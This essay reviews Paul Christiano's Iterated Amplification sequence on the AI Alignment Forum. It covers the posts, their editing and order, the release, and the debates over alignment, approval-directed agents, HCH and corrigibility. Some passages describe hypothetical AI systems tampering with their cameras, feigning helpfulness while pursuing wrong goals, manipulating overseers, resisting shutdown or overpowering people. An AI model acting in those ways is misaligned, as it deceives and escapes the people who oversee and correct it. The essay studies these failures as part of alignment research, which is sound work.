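The outline named most of the posts before the release began. The copy on GreaterWrong, titled *Iterated amplification*, lists 24 posts in five parts, followed by an appendix of frequently asked questions by Alex Zhu. The finished series has 22 posts in the same five parts, a preface and no appendix.

The amplification sequence left out most of Christiano's blog. Nineteen of its 22 posts are his own older essays. His index already had 41 titles in February 2016, before at least nine of the 22 posts were written, so there were many more to choose from by 2018. Rohin Shah's series on value learning instead took Christiano's "The easy goal inference problem is still hard" in the autumn and "Ambitious vs. narrow value learning" in January.

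LessWrong's automatic reading-time estimates for the preface and 19 of the posts add up to just under two and a half hours. This total excludes the research paper in part three, which the series only links to.

| Part | Post | Author | First published | On the Forum | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | Preface | Christiano | New | 10 Nov 2018 | Written for the series |
| 1. Problem statement | The Steering Problem | Christiano | 2014 | 13 Nov 2018 | Abridged, with a note that later posts supersede most of the original |
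| 1 | Clarifying "AI Alignment" | Christiano | 7 Apr 2018 | 15 Nov 2018 | Reprint |
| 1 | An unaligned benchmark | Christiano | 11 Mar 2018 | 17 Nov 2018* | Reprint |
| 1 | Prosaic AI alignment | Christiano | 19 Nov 2016 | 20 Nov 2018* | Reprint |
| 2. Basic intuition | Approval-directed agents | Christiano | 1 Dec 2014 | 22 Nov 2018 | Reprint, with a new note placing it in part two |
| 2 | Approval-directed bootstrapping | Christiano | Earlier, on the blog | 25 Nov 2018 | Reprint |
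| 2 | Humans Consulting HCH | Christiano | 29 Jan 2016 | 25 Nov 2018 | Reprint |
| 2 | Corrigibility | Christiano | 10 June 2017 | 27 Nov 2018 | Reprint |
| 3. The scheme | Iterated Distillation and Amplification | Ajeya Cotra | By 5 Mar 2018 | 30 Nov 2018 | Reprint of a guest post |
| 3 | Benign model-free RL | Christiano | 19 Mar 2017 | 2 Dec 2018 | Reprint |
| 3 | Factored Cognition | Andreas Stuhlmüller | May 2018 | 5 Dec 2018 | Transcript of a talk, with a new note on why it is there |
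| 3 | Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts | Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei | Oct 2018 | 6 Jan 2019 | Short entry linking to the paper |
| 3 | AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification | Christiano | 19 Oct 2017 | 9 Jan 2019 | Reprint |
| 4. What needs doing | Directions and desiderata for AI alignment | Christiano | By Mar 2017 | 13 Jan 2019 | Reprint |
| 4 | The reward engineering problem | Christiano | Earlier, on the blog | 16 Jan 2019 | Reprint |
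| 4 | Capability amplification | Christiano | Earlier, on the blog | 20 Jan 2019 | Reprint |
| 4 | Learning with catastrophes | Christiano | Earlier, on the blog | 20–24 Jan 2019 | Reprint |
| 5. Possible approaches | Thoughts on reward engineering | Christiano | Earlier, on the blog | 24 Jan 2019 | Reprint |
| 5 | Techniques for optimizing worst-case performance | Christiano | Earlier, on the blog | 28 Jan 2019 | Reprint |
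| 5 | Reliability amplification | Christiano | Earlier, on the blog | 31 Jan 2019 | Reprint |
| 5 | Security amplification | Christiano | Earlier, on the blog | 6 Feb 2019 | Reprint |
| 5 | Meta-execution | Christiano | Earlier, on the blog | 8 Feb 2019* | Reprint |

"Reprint" here means an older essay included without any announced revision. Most of the Forum dates are time stamps from LessWrong's topic page, *Iterated amplification*. An asterisk marks a date announced at the end of the preceding post.

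### Light editing

Nearly all the new writing is outside the essays themselves, in a preface and in introductions of a few sentences to each part. Reprints typically end with one line giving the original date and another naming the next post. Readers could see from the date that "Prosaic AI alignment" was almost exactly two years old when it reached the Forum. The dates were useful because both the field's vocabulary and the author's opinions had changed.

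Christiano made only one large cut, to "The Steering Problem". The Forum's version keeps the first two of the original's four parts. The introduction still refers to a discussion in "section 3" of reasons not to work on the problem, although Christiano removed that section.

"Clarifying 'AI Alignment'" needed less work because it was only seven months old. In its postscript, Christiano explains that he used to call the subject "the AI control problem" and changed the name after some people objected to it. Readers of the series needed to know this because older essays further on still use the old term.

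The essays also still refer to the posts that preceded them on the blog. In "Prosaic AI alignment", Christiano compares advanced AI to nuclear weapons as a destructive technology, "a situation I described in my last post". He meant the previous post on the blog in 2016, which the series omits. In the series, the essay follows "An unaligned benchmark", which describes a hypothetical training system and why it would be unsafe. "Benign model-free RL", a 2017 outline of the scheme for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, opens by recalling three research areas from "my last post", but in the series it follows Cotra's summary. Christiano appears to have meant "Directions and desiderata for AI alignment", which comes four places later in the series and reached the Forum six weeks after "Benign model-free RL".

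"Approval-directed agents" dates from December 2014. In its section on black-box search, in which designers test candidate systems by their behaviour without understanding how they work inside, Christiano argued that such a search probably could not produce an approval-directed agent. He later added a note there withdrawing that conclusion and saying that ongoing work would "hopefully be published in a clear format by the end of 2016". The Forum reprinted the essay with this note in November 2018, below a new note explaining that the essay opens part two. The old note was worth keeping because it openly records a change of mind, but readers in 2018 had to work out that its deadline had passed two years earlier and that the series they were reading was the nearest thing to the clear format it promised.

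*Corrigibility*, Christiano's 2017 essay on AI systems that help people correct them, kept its opening, "(Warning: rambling.)", when it became the eighth chapter of the sequence. The warning, which suits a personal blog, is a little odd in an introduction.

The essay on HCH, the idealised tree of people consulting copies of themselves, exists in two wordings. In Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH*, Christiano first describes a machine that imitates a person, then supposes that the person being imitated has such a machine too. The Forum's version names the person Hugh and gives the whole recursion in one sentence. The Arbital wording is arguably easier for a beginner. The Forum's text is dated January 2016, so the difference may well be older than the series and can't safely be counted as editing done in 2018. The Forum's version also points readers to "strong HCH", the later arrangement in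 which the copies can exchange messages, which at least flags the ambiguity that had confused readers of the blog.

Cotra's summary, which opened the central part of the series, assumes that the first assistant, trained by imitating a person, can acquire "nearly human-level capabilities". This had already misled people, and Christiano told a reader, Vladimir Slepnev, that he would probably correct it. The Forum later published the summary with the sentence unchanged, as another reader pointed out, and the blog's version had not changed either. This is the clearest example of the drawback of light editing, since the correction would have taken only a line or two.

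There were reasons to leave the texts unchanged. The reprints would stay consistent with older discussions of them, and rewriting nineteen essays would have been a lot of work for Christiano, who was a full-time researcher. But these were the same essays that had confused people on the blog, so any improvement in coherence had to come from selection, order and framing.

### Posts by other hands

Only two posts are credited to anyone other than Christiano, and both explain his scheme or a similar one. Cotra's post was already well known to the people building the site, since Habryka had linked to it on LessWrong in March 2018.

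"Factored Cognition" is the transcript of a talk by Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought, a non-profit studying whether people can solve hard problems by splitting them into small pieces. Stuhlmüller gave versions of the talk to three audiences in April and May 2018: at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, at a joint seminar of DeepMind and the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and at the institute. According to a note on the Forum, the transcript was included for its "very clear explanation" of some of the key ideas. Christiano was on Ought's board, so this was not an outsider's view.

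Unlike most of the reprints, the transcript includes a list of afterthoughts, headed "What I'd do differently now", in which Stuhlmüller corrects the talk on several points (Ought, 2018). He would describe distillation in terms of reinforcement learning instead of imitation, because imitation is easier to explain but probably not enough. He would also separate three ideas that the talk had run together. He admits to "a bit of a sleight of hand" in the examples, which show people splitting up fairly concrete questions. For problems far beyond the overseer, people would in effect have to specify general methods of learning and reasoning, which seems harder to get right. Adding a similar list to each of Christiano's older essays would have achieved much of what rewriting them would have.

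The entry for "Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts" takes about a minute to read and refers readers to the technical paper, which OpenAI had announced on 22 October. It is the twelfth of the 22 posts and the only one that presents experiments.

### What the preface asks of its reader

In the preface, Christiano says the series is meant to convey the intuitions behind iterated amplification, define it, and set out some of the open questions. He hopes it will give readers enough background to follow most public discussion of the subject, and that it will also be useful to people who never think about amplification again.

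Christiano intended the series for readers who want a "somewhat detailed understanding" and something "more structured than ai-alignment.com", his blog. The series does have more structure, since it groups the essays by topic, in parts with a stated purpose, whereas the blog presented them by date. It is not a textbook, and Christiano doesn't present it as one.

He says the series will be easier for readers with a working understanding of machine learning, statistics and online learning (the study of systems that learn from examples arriving one after another), and that familiarity with other work on alignment will also help. But he adds that it would be reasonable for readers to start anyway and skip whatever depends on background they lack.

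Habryka, one of the Forum's builders, had hoped that the series would bring newcomers into alignment research, but Christiano's prerequisites describe someone who already knows machine learning and other alignment work. That reader is new to Christiano's programme but not to the field. A physics student who had heard of AI risk the week before would fit Habryka's description but lack most of the prerequisites. The series could still serve both, since readers may skip things, but the preface leaves beginners, who are least able to judge, to decide what is safe to skip.

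Christiano's advice on where to start depends on the reader. Some might prefer to begin with part three, which describes the scheme, and go back if they can't see what is going on or why. People who already understand amplification might jump around parts four and five. Anyone bored by part one may skip it, but if later parts seem dull as well, "it's probably not going to get any better". (On GreaterWrong the finished page, *Iterated amplification*, numbers the parts from 0 to 4, so a visitor there who wants the third part has to open number 2.)

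He also says that each post after part one should stand on its own, as an answer to a basic question that the preceding posts raise. The posts link to one another freely and not always in order, but he says the series should make sense without the links. This seems mostly right, except where an old essay relies on a post that the reader hasn't reached, as "Benign model-free RL" does in its first sentence.

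The first four posts of part three, which Christiano calls the core of the series, explain variants of the same idea in different ways: a guest's summary, an abstract outline, a talk and a research paper. He recommends that readers find the clearest, concentrate on it and skim the rest. Offering several explanations was a sensible response to two years of confused readers, since nobody could be sure which would work for whom. It also shows that no single explanation had yet become the preferred one, even for Christiano.

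In the preface, Christiano writes that iterated amplification is still preliminary and is best understood as a research programme instead of a worked-out solution. He nevertheless considers it "the most concrete existing framework" for aligning powerful machine learning with human interests. The caveat on the first page was useful to readers who had mistaken his optimism for a claim to have solved alignment, a misunderstanding that Zhu had been trying to correct in July.

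### Reading order and order of writing

The essays in the first two parts are not in chronological order. The opening essay, on the steering problem, dates from 2014, and the next, on the definition of alignment, from April 2018. After these come essays from March 2018, November 2016 and December 2014, followed by HCH from January 2016 and corrigibility from June 2017. Part three is even less chronological, with essays dating from March 2017 to October 2018.

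Two of the most recent essays, the definition of alignment and the description of an unsafe system to compete against, therefore come second and third, where readers meet them as foundations. Someone reading the blog from the start met approval-directed agents first and found no clear statement of the problem they were supposed to solve until 2018. That order alone probably explains some of the confusion about his motives.

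The rearrangement makes the programme look more deductive than it was. In the series, a definition leads to a problem, then to some intuitions, and finally to a method. Historically, the intuitions came early, and the definition came late and was fitted to work already under way. Textbooks often reorder ideas like this, and it isn't dishonest, particularly with the original dates printed under the essays. But a newcomer shouldn't infer from the order that the method follows from the definition, or that accepting the definition commits anyone to the method.

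In his introduction to part two, Christiano writes that "these intuitions may be more important than the scheme itself". The four essays there are informal, and all of the dated ones are older than the best-known summaries of the scheme. He had already expressed a similar view in "Benign model-free RL", where he treats ALBA, his earlier explicit version, as one implementation of a general strategy and says that the strategy matters much more. Placing the intuitions before the scheme shows readers that the particular algorithm is replaceable.

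The series also places a correction before the argument it corrects. In "Benign model-free RL", from March 2017, Christiano tries to show that every agent in the training process stays *benign*, which roughly means that it acts in accordance with people's preferences. Three months later, in "Corrigibility", he wrote, "I should actually have been arguing for corrigibility rather than benignity", because a corrigible system tends to correct its own errors and so an approximate success may be enough. "Corrigibility" is eighth in the series and "Benign model-free RL" is tenth. A careful reader will therefore know, on reaching the older essay, that Christiano would now put its central claim differently, but others will wonder why corrigibility, presented as so important a few days before, is no longer discussed.

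*AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* also appears out of chronological order. In this two-minute essay from October 2017, Christiano compares his scheme with the Go-playing program. Cotra's later summary makes the same comparison at greater length but comes earlier in the series, so readers already know the comparison when they reach Christiano's version at the end of part three.

The least convincing choice is the opening essay, "The Steering Problem". It assumes that somebody has already built human-level abilities and asks how to make them useful, while most of the series is about how to train a system from scratch. One reader who had been through much of the series twice still could not connect this essay to the rest. The essay does give a reason to care, which the definition of alignment doesn't, and Pace defended it on that ground. Perhaps a new page of motivation, written in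 2018 with the actual scheme in mind, would have worked better than half of a document that its author had outgrown.

### The release

Until early December, the Forum kept almost exactly to the promised pace of a post every two or three days. It published the preface and eleven posts on eleven days between 10 November and 5 December, at an average interval of two and a half days. Two very short posts, "Approval-directed bootstrapping" and "Humans Consulting HCH", appeared on the same day.

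The series then paused for 32 days, according to the time stamps, between "Factored Cognition" on 5 December and the entry for the research paper on 6 January. The break fell in the middle of part three, so readers had seen three explanations of the scheme but had to wait for the experiments. After the new year, posts came out a little over three days apart on average, and the schedule slipped more than once. "Directions and desiderata for AI alignment" was due on 10 January and came out on the 13th, and "Security amplification" came out on 6 February, four days late. The team had planned six to eight weeks of introductory posts, which would have ended before Christmas.

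On the days between Christiano's posts, the Forum ran other series. Shah's "Future directions for ambitious value learning" came out the day after the preface. In the second half of November, most of the alternate slots went to "Fixed Points", a set of mathematical exercises by Scott Garrabrant, written partly with Sam Eisenstat. "Fixed Points" was not one of the three series Habryka had announced. In January, *Value Learning* again alternated with Christiano's posts.

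Taking turns kept something new on the site nearly every day and gave people time to discuss each essay before the next. It was also an odd way to present a structured argument. A regular visitor in late November would have read Christiano on approval, then Garrabrant on fixed points, then Christiano on HCH, then an issue of Shah's newsletter. The mix was even odder on LessWrong, where every post also appeared. "The Steering Problem" was posted there on the same day as a strategy guide for a card game and a dialogue about post-rationality. The series page and the notes at the foot of each post showed the structure that Christiano had promised, but readers who found the essays in the daily stream saw only the notes.

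The earlier outline of the series ended part five with two posts, "Universality and security amplification" and "Approval-maximizing representations", that are not on the finished series page, *Iterated amplification*. The introductions to the five parts did not change.

Losing the appendix mattered more, because Zhu's questions and answers were the only planned component written specifically for confused readers. They would have followed the last essay, and Christiano had already checked them for errors. It is unclear why they were dropped. They remained available as a separate post on LessWrong, but readers who didn't know about them might not find them there. The preface covers some of the same material, but it takes three minutes to read, compared with nineteen for Zhu's post, and lacks the post's corrections of specific mistakes.

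A reader noticed that "Security amplification" and "Meta-execution" were missing from the series overview, although both were announced in notes at the foot of other posts. Both are there now. "Meta-execution" still has a time stamp of 1 November 2018, nine days before the preface, although the note under "Security amplification" gives its release date as 8 February. The earlier date is probably when someone uploaded the text. Sorting the posts by date therefore puts the last chapter before the preface.

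## The opening posts, November 2018: the problem and the intuitions behind a solution

Christiano introduces part one on the Forum's series page, *Iterated amplification*, by calling its problem "both narrower and broader than you might expect". He doesn't explain how, but judging by the four essays that follow, the problem is narrower because it concerns only what an AI is trying to do, not whether the AI knows enough to succeed. It seems to be broader because a solution has to work for AI of any ability and add little overhead.

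### As useful as Hugh

*The steering problem* uses the example of an AI that has to run an academic conference. Spelling out exactly what makes a conference good would take very long and may be impossible. An AI that copies successful organisers can never do better than they do, and will probably do worse unless someone explains which of their habits matter. An AI that maximises participants' satisfaction, as measured by a questionnaire, will produce whatever the questionnaire measures. People usually solve this problem by giving the job to someone who cares how it turns out.

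Christiano turns this into a problem with a standard for success by comparing both the black-box abilities and the finished program with one human, called Hugh. A machine that assigns probabilities to statements is Hugh-level if its judgements are never predictably worse than Hugh's. A machine that learns from labelled examples is Hugh-level if its next guess is on average at least as good as Hugh's.

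The post also defines "as useful". A program is as useful as Hugh if any project that does a job by consulting him, or as many copies of him as its resources allow, can be converted to use the program instead. The converted project must not need much more time, money, computing power or human labour, or have serious new side effects. A program that refuses every request fails this test, even though it is harmless.

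The program must also improve as Hugh does. Hugh can't serve as a comparison for systems with abilities above human level, so Christiano sets a looser goal for them. They should work towards their owner's interests and be nearly as effective as the best goal-directed systems anyone could build from the same abilities.

These ready-made abilities are closer than they seem to a scheme that trains a system from the start. One of the black boxes is a learner that hasn't learned anything yet. To make it useful, the programmer has to decide which examples or rewards to give it, and a good way of deciding that is a training scheme.

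But Christiano's learner is guaranteed to match Hugh on average after any sequence of examples, and real neural networks have no such guarantee. His definition therefore rules out a network that does well in training and then goes badly wrong on something new. That failure is half of the danger described in the third essay. As a result, the steering problem raises the question of what to reward, but not whether the trained system is reliable.

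### Trying to do what the operator wants

In the second essay, "Clarifying 'AI Alignment'", Christiano explains that under his definition, an aligned AI only has to be trying to do what its operator wants. An AI that buys apples because it believes its operator likes them is still aligned even if the operator prefers oranges. He also allows that an aligned AI might build an unaligned one by mistake. The result could be as bad as anything researchers in the field worry about, but he would call the mistake a failure of knowledge or skill.

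Christiano admits that the definition is "extremely imprecise". The objective that shaped a system is not enough to determine what the system is trying to do. Evolution, for example, selected humans for reproductive success, but people do not spend their lives maximising it. He finds "what H wants" even more troublesome, and he counts clarifying it as part of the alignment problem.

Christiano also disliked broader definitions because they included subproblems that he thought were "much less urgent" and that probably needed quite different techniques. Readers argued about this post more than any other in the first two parts. The Forum's series page shows 86 comments on the eight posts, some of them from later years, and 73 are on this one.

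### The argument over the definition

Rohin Shah gave the definition a better rationale than the essay had. One can divide the job of building a helpful AI into defining the behaviour we want and finding a way to produce it. Shah read Christiano as proposing to divide it into *motivation* and *competence* instead, first building an AI that is trying to do what we want and then making it capable enough to succeed. This division is attractive because most of the urgent difficulty falls into the first part. A well-motivated AI will make mistakes, but it seems much less likely to cause human extinction. Habryka replied that the comment had cleared up several things and perhaps deserved to be its own post.

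Wei Dai accepted the division as a way to break up the work, but objected that it didn't separate the urgent problems from the less urgent ones. The new vocabulary put helping people understand their own values, and protecting those values from manipulation by other AIs, under competence, which to Dai implied that they mattered less. Dai felt that merely using the word "alignment" in Christiano's sense meant accepting his priorities.

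Dai also objected that MIRI's writers already used "alignment" for the whole research topic of making advanced AI turn out well. A reader who knew that meaning and heard that somebody was optimistic about Christiano's work on alignment could conclude that the whole topic was easier than anybody had said. Christiano answered that he had adopted the term in 2017 at the suggestion of MIRI's Rob Bensinger, and that MIRI had first used it for systems that reliably pursue beneficial goals. He added that essentially all of MIRI's work fitted his definition. The history partly supports both of them, since usage was inconsistent before Christiano wrote about it.

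Christiano agreed that it was bad to use a definition to imply that some research deserved more or less priority. He said he should not have written the sentence about less urgent subproblems, which is still in the essay. He kept the narrow definition because he wanted to discuss, attempt and compare the problems separately. Shah also came to favour the division without the claim about urgency, but suspected it was too late to separate the two.

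The disagreement about substance was harder to settle. Dai worried that even an aligned AI could damage human values by accident. It might give people power faster than their moral development could keep up, or offer them pleasures more addictive than video games. In trying to help, it might invent wrong but extremely persuasive moral arguments. Christiano agreed that this could happen but had estimated that work on it was about ten times less cost-effective.

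Shah expected a well-motivated AI to realise that it should help people work out their values and avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until they had. Dai asked how an AI could tell which actions were high-impact before it knew what people valued. Dai also compared the human to a badly designed computer program full of security holes, and argued that a much more powerful AI could not safely ask the human just any question. In response, Shah proposed gradually extending what the AI does, so that people have time to deliberate, and relying on laws and norms for much of the rest.

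Dai then asked why the same reasoning did not make alignment itself less urgent, since people could also agree to delay AI until somebody had solved it. Shah replied that the cases differ because it is easier to set norms for a technology before people start using it, and easier to bind one's future self than to give something up now. Dai answered that both had once been true of AI development, which nobody had stopped. This seems to me Dai's strongest point in the exchange, because it shifts the dispute from definitions to how well societies coordinate, and their record of coordinating is not encouraging.

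Later in the thread, Dai gave an example that bears directly on amplification. A machine that perfectly imitates a person who wants to help H can consult an *oracle*, an extremely intelligent question-answering system. The machine carelessly asks a question that requires the oracle to search for something dangerous, causing a disaster. Shah first called this a failure of competence rather than motivation, because the imitation meant well, but then decided that the combined system had no single motivation to judge. Dai pointed out that HCH is also a person consulting something more capable, so the same answer would mean that nobody could apply the definition to Christiano's own proposal.

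Christiano replied that it makes sense to ask what a group of agents is trying to do if the group is coherent. In Dai's example, the person and the oracle together are not aligned in situations where the person would ask the dangerous question. Shah largely came to agree. This view preserves the definition, but it means a system can be aligned in one situation and unaligned in another, so a developer needs to know which situations will arise. Dai added that HCH can be incoherent too, for example when Hugh asks one copy for an estimate of the user's goals and another for the action that best serves them, without noticing that the estimate is poor.

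Vanessa Kosoy, who wanted mathematical guarantees, thought the narrow definition too weak as well as too vague. In one of Kosoy's examples, an AI becomes convinced that it lives in a simulation where its user would approve of some irreversible act. It acts with good intentions, and the real user suffers the consequences. Shah thought this possible but surprising, especially in a system trained to accept correction. Kosoy took the reply as an admission that good intentions were not enough unless the system also accepted correction.

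Christiano eventually settled on a more specific name for the narrow problem, "intent alignment", which he used in the 2021 interview with Filan. The name solved the vocabulary problem Dai had raised, but it did not appear in the series, so newcomers who read the essay without the comments still learned the contested word.

### An unsafe system to compete with

In "An unaligned benchmark", Christiano describes an AI that developers might build if they ignored safety. It has three components that learn in parallel. The first learns to predict what the AI will observe after each possible action. The second learns to predict how people would score sequences of actions and observations. The third learns to choose actions that lead to high scores, using roughly AlphaZero's method. People keep scoring the sequences that the system rates as most promising.

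The first danger is that the system does exactly what its designers asked. As its plans become too complicated to follow, people can judge them only by the predicted observations. They might ask whether humans remain in control, but observations can show only that humans *appear* to be. They might instead ask whether the resulting world is good, but then they would have to judge the entire far future from what appears on a screen. In both cases, it will often be easier for the system to tamper with its cameras than to improve what they record.

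The second danger arises even if the scores are right. Many different networks could perform equally well in training, and some of them would pursue the wrong goals. Christiano expects training to produce a mixture of somewhat mistaken goals and a tendency to appear helpful in order to achieve them. Such a system might behave well until circumstances changed, and many copies might then fail at the same time.

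The two dangers can also combine. The scoring model may assign absurdly high values to strange observations that never came up in training. Developers can correct these errors one at a time as the system finds them, but each correction makes the remaining errors harder to reach. Christiano suggests that eventually only a system that physically overpowers the people in its way can reach them.

Christiano called this design a *benchmark* because a safe AI has to compete with it. The further the safe version falls short, the more pressure everyone will feel to give up on safety and take their chances. This repeats the steering problem's demand for usefulness, but measures it against a competing design. He claimed only that his research had a chance of producing an AI that nearly matched the benchmark without doing anything terrible. He still needed a reliable way to remove bad behaviour from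 a trained system, a good enough method of amplification, and a usable idea of what "bad" means, for which his leading candidate was "incorrigible".

### Why start from known methods

The benchmark uses existing methods, a choice Christiano defends in "Prosaic AI alignment". *Prosaic* AI is advanced AI that developers build by scaling up known techniques, without learning anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. In 2016 he put the chance of prosaic AI at more than 10 per cent, an estimate that looks low now that the leading systems are large neural networks.

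He illustrates the danger with a company that runs itself and learns by trial and error to maximise its profit. It might sell cheaper goods than its competitors, but it might also influence governments and extort its rivals. While it is weak, the law can restrain it and the shareholders can collect the profit. Once it is far more capable than the shareholders and the people who enforce the law, nobody has a ready way to make it serve the shareholders' wishes, let alone everyone else's. Developers could agree to use only weaker systems they can control, but anyone who broke the agreement would gain an advantage.

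Christiano also argues for starting work before the details of advanced AI are known. He says the details matter less than people think, and he limits how much value early work could lose without them. Suppose the right approach depends entirely on which of several designs is eventually built, and the most likely one has probability *p*. A researcher who assumes that design will be right with probability *p*, so knowing the design in advance would make the work at most 1/*p* times as valuable. If *p* is one quarter, early work is worth at least a quarter as much as work done with that knowledge. A commenter observed that a group of researchers could do better by dividing the likely designs among themselves.

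Some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought nobody could align prosaic AI and that safety required a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano answered that showing a problem has no solution is very hard, because it requires ruling out every approach anyone might invent. He also thought strong evidence of impossibility would be valuable, because it might persuade AI developers to coordinate or change course. In that week's Alignment Newsletter, Shah agreed with the essay "quite strongly".

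A reader writing as TurnTrout later objected to Christiano's statement that nobody can use reinforcement learning to carry out human wishes. TurnTrout argued that rewards shape how a system thinks and that the system does not necessarily come to want them, so well-chosen rewards might produce a system that cares about human wishes. Christiano agreed that a trained system need not be trying to get reward, but said his point was that nobody knew how to choose the rewards. TurnTrout accepted that this was probably what Christiano had meant in the essay.

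### Approval instead of results

Part two starts with the approval-directed agent, Christiano's alternative to giving an AI a goal. He calls the agent Arthur. Since Arthur can only estimate Hugh's ratings, its rule is:

*chosen action* = the action *a* that maximises E[Hugh's rating of *a*]

Here E means the average over Arthur's uncertainty about what Hugh would say. A goal-directed chess program plays the move most likely to win, while Arthur plays the move Hugh would think best, so Arthur loses to a grandmaster if Hugh would. The advantage of this approach is that a mistake in describing Hugh's approval tends to produce a useless assistant, whereas a mistake in describing a goal can produce a determined opponent. If Hugh is apathetic and rates carelessly, Arthur becomes careless too, but Hugh can notice and correct this.

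Arthur's choice under this rule depends on how Hugh uses the rating scale. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so Arthur drives onto the bridge. If Hugh instead sees a needless detour as a trivial fault and rates the detour 0.995 whether or not the bridge is sound, the detour has a higher expected rating than crossing, which stays at 0.99, so Arthur takes the detour.

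Hugh needs to become more capable as Arthur does, so he may consult Arthur while rating Arthur's actions. In the short essay "Approval-directed bootstrapping", Christiano suggests that developers ask Hugh for a real rating only some of the time and train a model on his answers, so that Arthur and Hugh improve together.

### Whether the errors only move

Several readers doubted that this changed much. One noted that Arthur still searches for the action with the highest score, and asked whether the point wasn't to avoid goal-directed behaviour. Rice's *Possibility of act-based agents* collects this and similar doubts, including the worry that an agent which avoids maximising because Hugh disapproves of it still needs some other procedure, which nobody has specified.

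Another reader imagined describing every possible action to a simulated Hugh, who would rate his approval of each on a dial. Some description would be so manipulative that it brainwashed Hugh into turning the dial all the way up. The reply was that a search over single actions can still find one that leads Hugh to approve, but that the harm comes from describing the action to Hugh, not from carrying it out. This is only partly reassuring, since Arthur would still choose actions based on corrupted ratings.

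A further answer in Christiano's essay is to apply approval *inside* Arthur as well. Arthur would then perform each step of its reasoning because Hugh would approve of that step, and would not look for flaws in Hugh's ratings. The same reader couldn't see how this avoided Hugh's errors "rather than moving them one level down". A reply conceded much of the point. Even a stupid process for proposing actions will find some that Hugh misjudges if it searches for long enough, so ideally Hugh should be smarter than whatever generates the proposals. Amplification is meant to supply that smarter Hugh.

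I think the reader was right that the errors remain, though they become smaller and easier to catch. Hugh can correct Arthur one action at a time, whereas writing down a goal would require him to judge the entire future. Shah argued in the Alignment Newsletter that the overseer need only be slightly smarter than the agent, provided that the agent cannot hide what it knows. Christiano acknowledges in Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* that the approach sheds little light on how a machine could doubt its own reasoning, and "just defers the problem to the human overseer".

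The intuition behind approval-directed agents can be sound even though it depends on a method that might fail. *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026) treats these agents as worth understanding even for readers who doubt that amplification could ever build them.

### A tree of Hughs

Hugh can consult Arthur, and Arthur imitates a Hugh who can consult Arthur. Christiano says this process leads to HCH, an endless tree in which Hugh consults copies of himself.

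A finite version is easier to picture. Suppose that Kofi must decide whether to sign a 64-page contract, and that everyone in the tree can consult four others. Kofi gives 16 pages to each of four copies of himself. Each of them gives four pages to each of four more, and each of those hands single pages to another four. With three levels below Kofi, the tree contains

1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 people.

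Nobody reads more than one page or four short reports. If each person works for half an hour, the work totals 42.5 hours, but Kofi has an answer in two hours as long as everyone on a level works at the same time. A fourth level would add 256 people.

The example also shows how the tree can fail. If page 3 defines "the Fee" in an unusual way, the copy who reads page 60 will misunderstand the term. Kofi has to anticipate this, and perhaps first ask for a list of definitions to pass down. If he overlooks the problem, the other 84 people won't make up for it, because they are all copies of him.

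Readers on LessWrong asked how a process with no bottom level could ever finish. It isn't guaranteed to. If Hugh passes on every question unchanged, the questions are handed down forever and none gets answered. He will eventually get replies if he answers what he can and splits the rest into smaller questions. One reader suggested that there could be a "universal answer" that persuades whoever reads it to repeat it, and that would satisfy the definition of HCH. The person who replied agreed that HCH can have several solutions when the questions don't get smaller, and that somebody would have to rule out the bad ones.

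Another reader asked what a tree could achieve with ten levels, ten questions per person and one day for each person to think. That tree has 1,111,111,111 people, who together do about three million years of work. The answer was a guess that it could get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, at least if people could refer to material without reading all of it. The reply acknowledged that most people were less optimistic. The questioner was one of them, because one day isn't long enough to become fluent in calculus. Whether a billion people working for a day each can replace one person's years of study depends on facts about people that aren't part of the definition of HCH.

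The Forum's page counts no comments under the HCH essay, so researchers who read the series only there would have missed these exchanges.

Christiano offered HCH as the best precise definition he had of "a human's enlightened judgment", not as something to build. A real system can only approximate it. One version trains a predictor to say what a person would answer after consulting that same predictor. It can be no more capable than the predictor, and Christiano suspected it would be less capable. A similar version that chooses answers to maximise a person's evaluation might do better. He also thought that a cautious Hugh who refuses to look at risky ideas is more likely to stay true to his own interests but less likely to solve hard problems. Shah preferred the interactive process of bootstrapping because he thought a system is easier to control when people can keep giving it feedback.

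### Corrigibility

An overseer who makes mistakes needs an AI that helps fix them. Researchers had often used "corrigible" for an AI that lets people switch it off. In *Corrigibility*, Christiano uses the word as broadly as possible, for an AI that helps him find out whether he built the right AI, keeps him informed, helps him clarify his preferences, and leaves him in effective control of his resources.

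He argues that approval-directed agents can have this property without special mechanisms. A system with a long-term goal has a reason to resist being switched off, because it cannot achieve the goal afterwards. An approval-directed agent turns off when Hugh presses the button because Hugh would prefer it to. It doesn't need to understand Hugh deeply to predict that he would object to deception, and more capable systems should predict this better. However, the argument assumes an agent that already acts on Hugh's preferences, so it explains why such an agent would be corrigible but not how to train one.

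The second argument is that corrigibility tends to grow. An AI that is slightly wrong about Hugh's preferences can still tell that he would want the mistake fixed, so it helps fix it and builds successors that do the same. Christiano compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small step to one side leads back to the path, rather than on a balance beam. The balance beam describes an AI that accepts correction only because it shares Hugh's long-term aims, since a small difference in aims could make them adversaries. This matters for amplification because combining many assistants may cause the group's values to drift. The group should try to reverse the drift as long as it isn't large enough to destroy corrigibility.

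Shah wrote in the following Alignment Newsletter that he really liked this version and found it quite different from MIRI's. Yudkowsky, who had introduced the concept, thought Christiano was judging by human standards when he called corrigible behaviour easy to predict. He also warned that an AI might seem corrigible while less capable than people, then reconsider that principle when it became more intelligent and act in extreme, unforeseen ways. Christiano replied that the AI would not hold corrigibility as a principle to reconsider, because training would build it into the way the AI reasons. Much of the disagreement depends on how a future AI would reason, which neither could test.

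One commenter asked whether corrigible AIs could make binding agreements with each other if their users could always overrule them. Someone replying conceded that an AI enforcing a treaty could not be corrigible by either party, but suggested that it might answer to a court instead, which leaves the problem of designing the court.

More seriously, Christiano conceded that an AI that learns corrigibility in training may not stay corrigible in situations unlike those it trained on, and that corrigibility cannot protect against its own failure. He thought the most plausible remedy was adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make a system misbehave and train it on them.

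## The later posts, to February 2019: the training scheme and its missing parts

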